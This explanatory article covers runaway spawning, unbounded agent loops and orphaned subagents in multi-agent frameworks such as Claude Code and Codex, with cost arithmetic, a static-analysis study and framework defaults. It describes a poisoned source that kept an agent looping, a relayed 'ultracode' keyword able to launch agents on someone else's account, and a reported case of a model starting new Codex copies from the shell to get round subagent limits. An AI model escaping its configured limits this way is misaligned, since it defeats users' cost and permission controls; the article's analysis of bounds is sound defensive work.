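# Runaway spawning and orphaned subagents in multi-agent AI frameworks

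## How agent frameworks launch and keep track of subagents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through tools such as a command line or a web search, and reads the results. An agent framework is the software that calls the model, executes the tools, and starts and stops agents. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two frameworks used mainly for programming. Both let one agent spawn another, which means starting a new agent or a new copy of an existing one. The original agent is the parent, and the agent it starts is its subagent.

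Spawning can go wrong in two main ways. In runaway spawning, the number of agents grows beyond what the task needs, with no effective bound. A bound is a limit that stops execution whatever the model outputs, such as a cap on turns, time or money. An orphan is an agent or process still running after the parent that should have ended it is gone. Either fault can cost money. Together they raise the harder question of whether an ordinary software fault, without malicious intent, could leave agents running that no responsible person both knows about and can stop. Such agents are ungoverned. The answer depends largely on where a new agent runs and what its parent keeps that can still reach it.

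### The agent loop

Every agent runs the same cycle, which Bolin (2026) describes for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The framework combines the user's request and its own standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for the framework to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The framework executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a reply with no tool call. Bolin calls everything between the user's message and that reply a "turn" and notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of tool calls.

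So the loop has no fixed length and ends when the model's output takes a particular form. If that never happens, only a limit in the framework will end the loop. The next section covers cases where that limit was missing or had no effect.

Codex also resends the whole conversation with every model call, so the prompt grows as the loop runs. Model providers measure and bill this text in tokens, units of about a word or less. If the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds d more, then n calls send nP + d·n(n−1)/2 tokens in total. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 added per step (invented but unremarkable numbers), the fiftieth call sends 108,000 tokens and all fifty send 2.95 million. Bolin acknowledges that the volume of data grows quadratically. However, providers can cache the work they have already done on an unchanged opening stretch of the prompt, and when the cache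 works, the computation grows only linearly. A model also has a context window, a maximum number of tokens per call, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute once it passes a threshold.

### One request, from parent to subagent and back

OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the feature in Codex, gives a good example. A user's prompt asks Codex to review a proposed code change on six points: security, code quality, bugs, race conditions, unreliable tests and maintainability. It tells Codex to spawn one agent per point, wait for all of them, and summarize the results.

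To start a subagent, the parent's model makes a tool call, which the agent loop treats like any other. HexDocs' *Subagents*, documentation for a third-party library, lists Codex's version of the tool as `spawn_agent`, alongside `send_input`, `resume_agent`, `wait` and `close_agent`. The framework executes the call by opening a new conversation and starting a second agent loop on it.

According to Anthropic, a Claude Code subagent normally starts with its own system prompt (the standing instructions for that kind of agent), a task message written by the parent's model, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's state. It does not receive the parent's conversation or the files the parent has already read, so it has to find again whatever the task message leaves out. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation so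 far.

The security subagent then runs its own loop, reading files and running searches, until its model returns a reply with no tool call. The framework adds only this final reply, the subagent's report, to the parent's context. The file contents and false starts stay in the subagent's own conversation. Once all six reports are in, the parent's model combines them into one answer.

Anthropic distinguishes foreground subagents, which block the main conversation until they finish, from background subagents, which run while the conversation continues and deliver their results as a notification. In Claude Code, nearly all subagents that the main conversation spawns now run in the background by default.

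### Three ways to launch, and what the parent holds

**Inside the parent's program.** The six reviewers above run as extra conversations within one running copy of the framework. In the simplest case, the parent makes a function call that returns when the subagent finishes. A background subagent needs something more durable, so the framework gives it an identifier. Claude Code issues an agent ID, which the parent can use to message or stop the subagent. Codex arranges its agents as a tree of named threads, and *Codex source dive subagents*, a blog post on its source code, gives paths such as `/root/schema_audit` as examples. The whole tree runs in one program, and the agents' loops end if that program ends, which makes this the easiest kind of launch to clean up after.

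An agent can launch a subagent as a separate process or session. A process is a running program with its own memory, and the operating system identifies each one by a number. Codex, for example, gives its model a shell tool that starts new processes on the user's machine. An agent with a shell can start a test server, a long build or another copy of the agent framework without using the subagent feature. The launching program has the process number, and it can check whether the process still exists, read its output and send it a signal to stop. But the child can keep running after its parent ends, because the operating system treats it as a separate program. Anthropic notes that a background subagent can similarly leave a shell command running after its turn is over, though Claude Code still tracks the command and notifies the subagent when it ends.

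Claude Code also lets users run many independent sessions and monitor them from one place, or have Claude spawn and supervise a team of sessions. Team members exchange structured messages, including shutdown requests. A shutdown request works only if the receiving session can process it.

An agent can run as a remote task on a provider's servers. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes a service that runs the Codex loop on OpenAI's servers and sends tool calls to a sandbox, an isolated environment for executing them, which the customer can host. A developer starts an agent with one API call (a request from one program to another over the network) that names the model, the tools and the environment. The sample code in OpenAI's *Agents API* guide also allows up to four subagents at once, so a single call can start a parent and four subagents on OpenAI's servers.

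Here the caller holds a reference to a session, with no process to signal and no function call that ties the child's lifetime to its own. It can watch and stop only what the provider's interface exposes, and closing the program that made the request does not in itself end the remote loop. Users may also be able to see subagents without being able to control them individually. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for general office tasks, runs subagents in a hosted environment. According to OpenAI's guide, the web sidebar displays their activity but has no control for stopping or redirecting a single one. In the editor extension for Codex, by contrast, a panel lets the user stop all running subagents.

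A later section covers how well these handles work when a parent has to stop its children. The further a child runs from the parent's own program, the less likely it is to stop when the parent disappears.

### Why people use subagents, and why they cost extra

The obvious reason to run subagents in parallel is speed, since the whole group takes only as long as its slowest member. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an account of one programming session with Claude Code, Garg (2026) describes three subagents that ran side by side for about twelve, seven, and five and a half minutes. The wait was therefore about twelve minutes, and Garg estimates that running them in sequence would have taken about twenty-five.

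The other reason is to keep side material out of the parent's context. OpenAI calls it "context pollution" when useful information gets buried under logs, search results and other intermediate output, and "context rot" when a model's performance declines as a conversation fills with less relevant detail. A subagent handles that material and passes back a summary. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, thinks this matters more than speed in long sessions, because anything that enters the parent's context stays there for every later step. He came to this view after twice following the parent's suggestion to check on the running agents. Each time, the tool put a background agent's entire raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens, into the main conversation. The parent's model later rated this as more wasteful than all the duplicated work of the four agents. Garg had no per-call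 token counts and treats that ranking as the model's own account of its mistake, though the transcripts did enter the conversation.

There are lesser reasons too. A subagent can run on a cheaper model, or with fewer tools and narrower permissions than its parent.

However, OpenAI states that subagent workflows consume more tokens than comparable single-agent runs, because each subagent does its own model and tool work. On the same assumptions, the formula above gives only 950,000 tokens for five agents of ten steps each, against 2.95 million for one agent of fifty steps, but work rarely divides so cleanly. Each subagent starts with its own instructions and then has to orient itself. Two of the four agents in Garg's session worked in the same area of the code, and each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before it could begin. The parent also uses tokens to write the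 assignments and read the reports. Caching shrinks the saving further, because a provider can cheaply process a single agent's long repeated prompt, while a fresh subagent's reading is new. Forks are cheaper than fresh subagents because a fork's first request can reuse the parent's cache. OpenAI gives no multiplier for the extra tokens, and it probably varies too much between tasks for one number to be useful.

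### How common the practice is

Running several agents at once is now common among users of these tools. The best evidence is *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage records by OpenAI staff and academic co-authors. It found that more than 10% of users manage three or more concurrent agents at some point each week.

The body of the paper supports this, with some qualifications. The researchers measured the most turns each user had running at once in different threads during the week before June 11, 2026, ignoring overlaps of under 30 seconds. About 64% of individual users and 67% of users on business accounts never had two turns running at once. Most of the rest peaked at two, so at most about 18% of individuals and 16% of business users could have reached three, which is consistent with the headline. At OpenAI, by contrast, only 10.7% of employees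 kept to one agent at a time, and nearly 28.6% had five or more running together at some point in the week. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent turns in an average day, which requires several agents in parallel.

The measure counts overlapping threads, though, including any that a person opened by hand, so it is evidence about parallel agents in general, not specifically about subagents that a parent spawned. The population is also narrow, since fewer than 1% of the individuals active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the preceding 28 days, compared with 17.3% of business users. And as The Next Web pointed out, every statistic in the paper comes from a company with a financial interest in the product. Still, the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, so even a modest share is a growing number of people.

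For subagents in the strict sense, the default settings are more informative than the survey. Current releases of Codex enable subagents by default, and Claude Code ships with several built in. Users are also becoming less involved in the decision to spawn. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide stated that Codex spawned subagents only on an explicit request. The later version adds that Codex may do so when a project's instruction files call for it, and that ChatGPT's Ultra setting can delegate unprompted where parallel work would help. Claude Code already delegates on its own by matching the task against a short description of each available subagent.

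### A loop, a growing tree and an orphan

The six-point review can go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse. The first is a runaway loop, in which one agent or a fixed group of agents repeats costly steps with no effective bound. For example, the subagent assigned to unreliable tests might run the test suite, see a failure, make a change that has no effect and run the suite again, for hours. The number of steps climbs, but there are still seven agents, the parent and its six subagents.

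In a different run, each of the six subagents splits its point into six parts and spawns an agent for each, and those agents do the same. There are 42 subagents after the second layer and 258 after the third. None of them has repeated a step, and each may be doing sensible work on its own piece. This growth in the tree of agents is runaway spawning.

Or the review may go well, except that the subagent checking for race conditions starts a test server as a separate process and the user closes the parent before anything shuts the server down. The server is then an orphan, because it keeps running after the parent that should have ended it has gone, even though nothing is looping or spawning. If the leftover process were another agent, caught in a loop like the one in the test suite, it would keep making model calls with no parent to cancel it, and the user might not find out until the bill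 arrived.

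## Loops that never reach a stopping condition

The subagent that reruns its test suite for hours has no limit that would stop it. It runs until its model happens to stop requesting tools or somebody notices and stops it.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this fault precisely enough for a program to check. It calls the fault an infinite agentic loop, meaning a feedback path that keeps triggering costly or state-growing actions with no effective bound. A feedback path is any route by which the result of a step leads back to another round of the same steps, such as an ordinary loop in the code, a function that calls itself, a retry after an error, a tool that starts the agent again, or two agents that keep replying to each other. Costly actions include model calls, tool calls and launches of other agents. State-growing actions add to whatever the program carries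 into the next round, usually the conversation history.

"Infinite" is a slightly misleading word for these loops, because a loop meets the definition if nothing guarantees that it will end. Many such loops finish on their own nearly every time.

### Exits and bounds

Almost every agent loop has an exit condition, but only some conditions guarantee that the loop will end. Hou and colleagues distinguish loops whose continuation depends on fixed program logic from loops that continue according to the model's output, a tool's result, the state of an outside system, or an error. A counter that rises by one each round can guarantee that a loop ends after 25 rounds. A loop that ends when the model stops requesting tools has no such guarantee, because the model's next output depends on what it has just read, which may be the same failing test as last time. Similarly, a loop that retries until a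 server answers will never end if the server is down for good.

When the model decides when a loop ends, the text it reads can keep the loop running. The security company Forcepoint simulated a research agent reading a poisoned source that returned more "related topics" every time the agent consulted it. SC Media reports that the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10, while a version with a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic cut-off made one call at a cost of two cents. The dollar figures are not very informative because Forcepoint chose both the 500-call ceiling and the price per call. The agent was following its instructions throughout, and a source that kept returning new topics by accident would have had the same effect.

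LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, all libraries for building agents, each have a setting that limits the number of iterations, steps or turns. Developers can leave this setting out, switch it off, set it too high to matter or, more subtly, attach it to the wrong part of the program.

A limit bounds a loop only if it constrains the path that repeats, a property Hou and colleagues call bound coverage. Suppose an agent that writes reports is capped at ten turns, and an evaluator, a separate model call, grades each report and sends bad ones back. Each rejection restarts the agent with a fresh turn count, so after k rejections it may have used 10(k + 1) turns, and nothing limits k. To bound the total, the developer has to cap the rejections or give the whole run one shared budget. A turn cap on each subagent also fails to bound the total if the parent can start a replacement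 whenever a subagent returns without an answer.

A low step limit everywhere would be simple, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives 25 steps as an example of a hard limit, warns that such a limit throws away work on tasks that need more steps. A single Codex turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, so 25 would be far too low there. The guide also describes ways to detect a loop early. A framework can compare a fingerprint of the latest actions and results with earlier ones, or flag consecutive actions that are nearly identical in meaning. However, an agent that changes one character of its command each time produces a new fingerprint with every step, so the first method can miss the loop. The guide recommends combining such detectors with a maximum number of iterations, which seems right because only the maximum works whatever the agent does.

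### A web search with no last round

One of the faults Hou and colleagues found is in the open-source project bisheng, in a function that passes requests to models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each reply includes a label, `finish_reason`, that records why the model stopped writing. The function keeps looping while this label is empty or equal to `tool_calls`.

Each round, the function sends the conversation to the model and reads the label. If the model has requested a web search, the function appends the model's message and a tool message to the conversation and starts another round. When the model writes an answer instead, the label changes and the loop ends. The function has no cap on rounds or tool calls and no timeout, so the loop continues as long as the model keeps requesting searches.

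When the model requests a tool other than web search, a `break` statement exits the inner loop over the requested tools but not the outer loop. The label is still `tool_calls`, so the outer loop calls the model again. If the unsupported tool was first on the list, the function sends exactly the same conversation that produced the request.

The loop also sits inside a wrapper, a layer of code that looks from outside like a single model call. An agent built on top of the wrapper could have a sensible turn limit, but that limit would count the whole loop as part of one turn. So a cap on one loop doesn't necessarily limit the loops inside or outside it.

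In two other cases, developers handled malformed replies in a fairly ordinary way, by retrying, but set no limit on the number of retries. LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it can parse the reply and accept the plan, discarding any parsing errors. An assistant published by NVIDIA loops until the model produces something usable. If the reply is empty, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again.

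### Searching 6,549 projects for the fault

To see how common the problem is, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that analyzes source code without running it. They collected 6,549 Python repositories from GitHub, each with at least one star and containing an application built on one of eight agent frameworks. They excluded tutorials and the frameworks themselves.

IAL-Scan converts each project into a graph of its loops, model calls, tool calls and growing data, including connections that a framework makes implicitly. It finds cycles in the graph, drops harmless ones such as a loop that reads through pages of results, and checks whether each remaining cycle is bounded. This produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then removed candidates it classified as safe, leaving 74 alerts. Two of the researchers independently reviewed every alert and agreed on 94.6%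 of them before discussing the others. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. In the six false alarms, the loop was real but had a bound that the analysis missed, such as a framework's default limit of three iterations.

| Failure pattern | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retry with no bound | 17 | 25.0% |
| Repeated tool calls with no bound | 16 | 23.5% |
| Multi-agent chat with no turn limit | 14 | 20.6% |
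| Workflow loop with no effective bound | 9 | 13.2% |
| Messages that re-enter the agent with no bound | 7 | 10.3% |
| Feedback through a nested run, delegation or an evaluator | 5 | 7.4% |

LiteRAG belongs in the retry group, and bisheng and the NVIDIA assistant belong in the tool-call group. In the multi-agent chats, the agents keep responding to each other's messages, and the developer has relied on one of them to announce that the work is finished. About two thirds of the failures were in projects built on LangGraph or AutoGen. Both frameworks express loops through configuration instead of visible loop statements, which may make a missing bound harder to spot. That share also depends on how many projects use each framework.

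To look for missed cases, the researchers gave the 264 candidate projects to Codex and, separately, to GPT-5.5 by direct prompting. They reviewed the 239 places that only these alternatives had flagged and found seven more real failures. Seven is a minimum, because the check covered only projects where IAL-Scan already had a candidate and only faults that one of the alternatives flagged. The filtering step also gives inconsistent results. Two repeat runs on the same candidates kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures.

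The share of agent projects with runaway loops could be higher or lower than the 0.7% obtained by dividing 47 by 6,549. The confirmed failures are faults visible in code, and the study didn't observe any of these loops running away. The bisheng function could run for years without trouble if the model always answers after a search or two. GitHub stars are also a poor measure of whether anyone uses a project. But the study may miss other cases, because it covers only Python and eight frameworks and excludes what Hou and colleagues call purely semantic lack of progress, where the code looks fine but the agent achieves nothing. An agent with a cap of 5,000 turns could waste a lot of money without meeting their definition.

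The study shows that developers, including a large company, have published applications with this fault without intending harm. Evidence of loops that ran away in practice has to come from other sources, mainly users' bills, which a later section examines.

### Repetition in recorded runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in 150 traces, or step-by-step records of agent runs, into 14 types, with high agreement between the human annotators. They then had a language model apply the types to more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Step repetition, in which agents needlessly redo completed steps, made up 15.7% of the failures. In another 12.4%, agents didn't recognize the condition that should have ended their work.

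Together these types account for more than a quarter of the labelled failures. The percentages are shares of failures, so the 15.7% figure doesn't mean that 15.7% of runs got stuck. A repeated step isn't necessarily a runaway either, since an agent may redo something twice and then move on. The traces come from older models, of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation.

Newer models repeat themselves too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents carrying out investigations and again found step repetition to be the most common failure, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful traces and only 59% of its failed ones. Some of this repetition is probably normal exploration, like a person rereading a file. Repetition alone is therefore a poor warning sign, which is another reason to use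 a cap that doesn't depend on recognizing a loop.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews earlier benchmark studies and notes that failed attempts cost more than successful ones, with the extra tokens going to repeated views of files, retry loops and further output after the agent already had a working solution.

### What rereading costs

Because of this resending, a loop's cost rises faster than its length. Suppose the first prompt is 2,000 tokens long, each turn (one model call and its tool result) adds another 2,000, and the provider charges $5 per million input tokens. Turn n then has 2,000n input tokens, and the earlier formula for the total over n turns simplifies to 1,000 × n(n + 1).

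The table leaves out the cost of the model's output. Its last column assumes the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed, and that this discount applies to everything except the 2,000 new tokens in each turn.

| Turns | Tokens read | Cost with no caching | Cost with perfect caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1 million | $50.50 | $5.95 |
| 200 | 40.2 million | $201.00 | $21.90 |
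| 400 | 160.4 million | $802.00 | $83.80 |

Four times as many turns cost almost sixteen times as much without caching and about fourteen times as much with it. Caching makes the bill much smaller, but rereading the whole context still costs money. Without caching, the 400th turn alone costs $4, even if the agent only reruns the same test.

The example's assumed sizes are realistic. Vaughan's *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (2026) cites a study of 13.5 million production sessions in which the median model call read 68,000 tokens and wrote 247. The example reaches 68,000 tokens at turn 34. The median session lasted 4.2 minutes, so most sessions end before the quadratic growth becomes a problem. The mean was 62.6 minutes, so a small number of very long sessions account for much of the total session time.

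OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, estimates that the cost per turn can climb from about a tenth of a cent to about 50 cents by turn 100. Price limits on individual requests won't catch this growth. In an explanation quoted by SC Media, OWASP says that each request stays within budget, so none triggers a rate limit.

In practice, frameworks such as Codex shorten the conversation when it passes a threshold. Suppose the framework in the example keeps every call at or below 200,000 tokens. The first 100 turns still cost $50.50 without caching. After that, each turn costs at most $1, so 400 turns cost no more than $350.50, plus the cost of writing summaries. The total cost now grows linearly, but still without limit. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) notes that compression thresholds in general limit the size of one call, not the total across calls.

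Shortening the conversation can even raise the bill. When the framework rewrites an early part, the provider has to process the text after it as new, at full price. The agent may also need the removed text. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment where removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the billed cost by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again.

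### Codex's goal mode and a parent that kept checking

Some loops are deliberate. Since version 0.128.0, Codex has let users set a goal, and it starts new turns by itself until the goal is met. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, calls this OpenAI's version of the "Ralph loop", in which programmers run an agent on the same instructions repeatedly until the work is done.

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* lists what can stop a goal: success, a blocker that needs the user's input, a pause, an interruption, the user clearing the goal, or a budget limit. Success and blockers depend largely on the model's judgment, although OpenAI instructs it to check the goal against concrete evidence such as test results. Pausing, interrupting and clearing require a person to be there. Only the budget is a hard limit. To prevent idle loops, Codex also doesn't start another automatic turn if the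 last one made no tool call.

*Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, published by the software company Relux Works in September 2026, describes how a goal can keep looping without making progress. The analysis uses the company's own session logs, which it hasn't published. In the session that prompted the investigation, a parent agent in goal mode had launched subagents and was waiting for them to finish. Codex started each new turn 0.03 seconds after the previous one ended. According to Relux Works, Codex recognized that the agent was waiting only if the model had checked on a live process. Codex had a tool for pausing but offered it only to GPT-6 Astra, and this session ran on Muse Spark 1.3. The parent therefore kept checking on its subagents, ending its turn, and immediately starting another.

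The session ran 173 of these automatic turns in 48 minutes, about one every 17 seconds, and each reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens. It stopped when it hit the model provider's rate limit. OpenAI's guard would not have helped, because checking on a process is a tool call. The number of agents never grew, and the parent accomplished nothing in that time beyond confirming that its subagents were still busy.

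Waiting for a notification, as Claude Code does with its background subagents, uses far fewer tokens because the framework makes no model calls in the meantime. Relux Works estimates that an hour of waiting in Codex's goal mode uses 83 to 188 million input tokens, compared with perhaps half a million if the framework handled waiting properly. At the price used above of $5 per million tokens, with every token discounted to a tenth, the 83 to 188 million tokens would cost about $42 to $94.

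Relux Works analyzed 3,808 Codex sessions from July to September 2026 and found that the 52 using goal mode, 1.4% of the total, consumed half of the 59.2 billion input tokens. Those sessions averaged roughly 570 million tokens each, compared with about 8 million for the others. The company's $200-a-month account used up its weekly limit fifteen times over the summer, typically within 23 hours.

The half can't all be waste, because people set goals for their longest jobs, which would have used more tokens in any mode. The figures also reflect one company's working habits on one version of the software, 0.154. The provider had cached 97.8% of the input, so the tokens cost much less than the same number of uncached tokens would, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how cached tokens count against a subscription. Relux Works first claimed that they counted in full, then struck out the claim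 after readers on Reddit objected. Its description of the mechanism is easier to trust than its totals, because it links each step to Codex's public source code.

For its own work, the company is turning on the pause tool for other models, making the parent wait for all its subagents with a single call, and setting a token budget for every goal. It hasn't yet tested these changes at scale.

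## Agents that launch too many other agents

A run can also become expensive because the number of agents keeps rising, unlike in the Relux Works session, where the parent agent wasted tokens without launching any extra agents. The number can rise through wide spawning, in which one parent launches many subagents itself, or through recursive spawning, in which subagents launch their own subagents, which may do the same.

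A parent that launches 50 subagents creates a run of 51 agents. This becomes a runaway only if the parent loops, for example by launching a new batch whenever the last one returns nothing useful. Recursive spawning can run away without a loop, as in the code review described earlier, which grew to 258 subagents.

Anthropic described a mild case of over-spawning in its 2025 account of building Claude's research feature. Early versions made mistakes such as launching 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic's engineers then added rules to the lead agent's prompt that matched the number of subagents to the difficulty of the question, with a single agent for simple fact-finding. Rules like these make over-spawning less likely, but they don't guarantee a limit, because the model may not follow them.

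### How fast a tree of agents grows

If every agent launches b children until the tree extends d layers below the first agent, the total number of agents is 1 + b + b² + … + b^d, which equals (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1). In the table, each agent is assumed to use 50,000 tokens at $5 per million, which costs 25 cents.

| Layers below the first agent | Agents, 2 children each | Cost | Agents, 5 children each | Cost |
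|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $0.75 | 6 | $1.50 |
| 2 | 7 | $1.75 | 31 | $7.75 |
| 3 | 15 | $3.75 | 156 | $39.00 |
| 4 | 31 | $7.75 | 781 | $195.25 |
| 5 | 63 | $15.75 | 3,906 | $976.50 |

A tree with two children per agent stays small for the first few layers. But twelve layers below the root, the bottom layer has 4,096 agents, and the whole tree has 8,191 and costs about $2,048. With five children per agent, the bottom layer holds about 80% of the agents however deep the tree is, so removing that layer removes most of the cost.

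The price of $5 per million tokens is realistic, but it is only the input price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Output costs $30 per million, and cached input costs 50 cents per million. An agent that used 50,000 tokens by reading 15,000 new ones and 30,000 cached ones and writing 5,000 would cost about 26 cents, including OpenAI's surcharge for storing the new text in the cache. A working agent would probably use more than 50,000 tokens, since the median for a single model call in the production sessions cited earlier was 68,000 tokens read.

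The fork bomb is a simpler, long-known version of this fault. It is a program that does nothing but start copies of itself, which do the same until the machine can run no more processes. The usual defense is to limit how many processes one user can run at a time, which stops the growth because the copies never finish and free up places. The same kind of limit doesn't cap the total number of agents, because each agent that finishes leaves a place for another. Agents also do most of their computing on a provider's servers, so the user's machine may be lightly loaded while the bill rises.

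A fork bomb copies itself every time, whereas an agent's model decides whether to delegate. If each agent launches an average of m others and m is below 1, the expected size of the tree, including the first agent, is 1/(1 − m). That is two agents when m is 0.5 and ten when m is 0.9. When m is 1 or more, the expected size is infinite. A fairly small change in the instructions could therefore turn a tree that normally dies out into one that keeps growing. OpenAI similarly warns in its Codex documentation that allowing deeper nesting can turn broad delegation instructions into "repeated fan-out".

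### Which limits bound the total

A framework can limit the depth of the agent tree, the number of agents running at once, the total number launched during the run, or the total money spent on the run.

| Limit | Bounds the number of agents? | Bounds the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Only with a cap on children per agent | Only if each agent's spending also has a cap |
| Agents running at once | No | No |
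| Total agents in the run | Yes | Only if each agent's spending also has a cap |
| Money for the whole run | Yes, because every agent costs something | Yes |

A depth limit stops recursion but doesn't limit how many children each agent can launch. With a maximum depth of one, a parent can't have grandchildren, but it can launch a thousand children one after another. Adding a lifetime limit of five children per agent gives the totals in the table above.

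A limit on agents running at once slows the growth but doesn't reduce the total number launched, provided the framework queues the launches that don't fit. Suppose each agent in the 3,906-agent tree works for five minutes, launches its children and finishes. With no limit, the six layers take half an hour. With a limit of 20, the same tree takes a little over 16 hours and still costs $977. The limit gives a person more time to notice the problem, since the run costs at most about $60 an hour.

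If the framework refuses the extra launches instead of queuing them, the tree may stay smaller, because an agent that can't delegate may do the work itself. This also depends on parents keeping their slots while they wait for their children. Even then, a parent can launch a second batch when the first finishes.

Limiting the total number of agents to 1,000 limits the size of the tree, whatever its shape, but the cost still depends on how many tokens each agent uses. At 50,000 tokens each, those agents would cost $250, but at a million tokens each they would cost $5,000. A turn limit on each agent helps, as long as the framework doesn't reset the turn count when it restarts the agent.

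A spending limit restricts width, depth and repetition together, and it also caps the number of agents. For example, if each agent's first call reads at least 10,000 uncached tokens and therefore costs at least five cents, a $10 budget covers at most 200 agents. However, the limit also stops useful work, possibly when the run is nearly finished.

### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

These defaults come from Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026 and OpenAI's from May and June 2026. A dynamic workflow is a script that Claude writes to launch and coordinate many agents.

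| Feature | Layers below the main agent | Agents at once | Total agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagents | 3 | 20 | No limit |
| Claude Code dynamic workflows | Not specified | 16 | 1,000 per run |
| Codex subagents | 1 | 6 | No setting listed |

Claude Code's three layers happen to match the 156-agent tree, with the main conversation as the first agent, but its limit of 20 running subagents would keep the whole tree from running at once. If the main conversation launched five subagents and each tried to launch five more, the first 15 of those 25 launches would succeed and the other 10 would fail. Anthropic says the error message includes an instruction not to retry. Spawning works again once fewer than 20 subagents are running, and a session can launch any number in total.

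The limit of 20 isn't strict either. A finished subagent counts toward the limit again when Claude resumes it, but Claude Code doesn't check the limit first, so resumed subagents can push the count above 20. Agents in workflows and agent teams have separate limits.

Codex was more conservative. Its depth limit of one prevented recursive spawning through the subagent tool, and OpenAI advised users to keep that setting unless they needed recursion. OpenAI acknowledged that the six-thread limit doesn't remove the cost risk of deeper nesting. OpenAI kept both values in its June documentation.

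Codex may since have become more permissive. CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, hosts what appears to be the tool description from a newer version of Codex's multi-agent feature. According to this description, a spawned agent can spawn its own subagents, and the only limit mentioned is on the number of threads open at once. The text is an unofficial copy, so it's weak evidence of what Codex does by default.

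Of these features, only dynamic workflows have a limit on total agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives the reason as "Prevents runaway loops". The other controls on a workflow's size are only advice. Claude aims for fewer than ten agents by default, but a user's prompt can override that. Claude Code shows a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but the run continues.

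In an interactive session, a workflow that reaches a subscription's usage limit can pause until the limit resets, as long as that is within 24 hours, and then continue by itself. It can do this twice before the affected agents start to fail. A user who goes to bed thinking the limit has stopped an oversized run may find in the morning that it used up a second allowance.

### Settings that encourage spawning

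Claude Code's "ultracode" setting makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task in a session. It also removes the limit of 20 concurrent subagents, the large-workflow warning and, in automatic permission mode, the request for the user to approve the first workflow. Anthropic reasons that users who turn on ultracode have already agreed to large runs.

The limit of 1,000 agents still applies to each workflow, but one request can start several workflows. Anthropic gives the example of one workflow to understand the code, one to make the change and one to check it. Those three workflows could launch up to 3,000 agents in total, which would cost $750 on the earlier assumptions.

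Users can also start a single workflow in Claude Code by typing "ultracode" in a prompt. Before version 2.1.210, the keyword worked even when another program relayed it into the session in a webhook message or pull request comment. Someone who mentioned the feature in a comment could have launched a group of agents on a colleague's account. Claude Code now accepts the keyword only when a person types it.

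OpenAI's "ultra" setting, which lets the model delegate without being asked, coordinates a more modest four agents by default. On three benchmarks for which OpenAI published scores with and without ultra, GPT-5.6 Sol gained two or three points with it. For example, its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, rose from 88.8% to 91.9%.

Vaughan's *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* includes a third-party website's estimate that ultra uses 6 to 12 times as many tokens as a standard session. The token ranges that Vaughan reproduces, 50,000–150,000 for a standard session and 300,000–900,000 for ultra, give a ratio of six at both the low and high ends, so it isn't clear where the 12 comes from.

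Vaughan also describes two bug reports from Codex users that are more relevant to runaway spawning. In one, subagents ran on Sol with the ultra setting even though the user had configured cheaper models for them. If the setting that encourages delegation passes from parent to child, the depth limit may be the only thing preventing another layer. In the other, the model launched new copies of Codex from the command line because the normal subagent tool didn't give it enough control over subagents' models and permissions. A limit on the subagent tool doesn't count agents launched this way. Each copy presumably starts a new tree, with its own six slots and layer of children.

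These are individual users' reports, and Vaughan doesn't show that either case led to runaway growth. They illustrate why the number of tool calls can differ from the number of agents.

### Handing over less than the whole task

Some designers have tried to make delegation end by itself, without a depth limit. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe Lossless Context Management, a memory system for agents that they built into Volt, an open-source programming agent. Most of the paper is about summarizing long conversations, but the design also includes a rule against infinite delegation.

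Before a subagent in Volt can launch another subagent, it must state which part of the work it is handing over and which part it will do itself. If it can't name anything it is keeping, the software rejects the launch and tells the agent to do the work directly. The rule is meant to prevent an agent from passing its entire task to a subagent, which passes the same task to another, so that no agent ever does the work.

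Ehrlich and Blackman argue that each level of delegation must involve less responsibility than the one above, so the chain has to end and a depth limit is unnecessary. They contrast their approach with Recursive Language Models, an earlier design in which a model writes code that calls models on pieces of its input, with a fixed depth limit.

The argument works if the task consists of countable pieces and every agent keeps at least one. An agent with 100 files can hand over at most 99, and the next can hand over at most 98, so the chain can't contain more than 100 agents. That is still far too many nested agents for most jobs.

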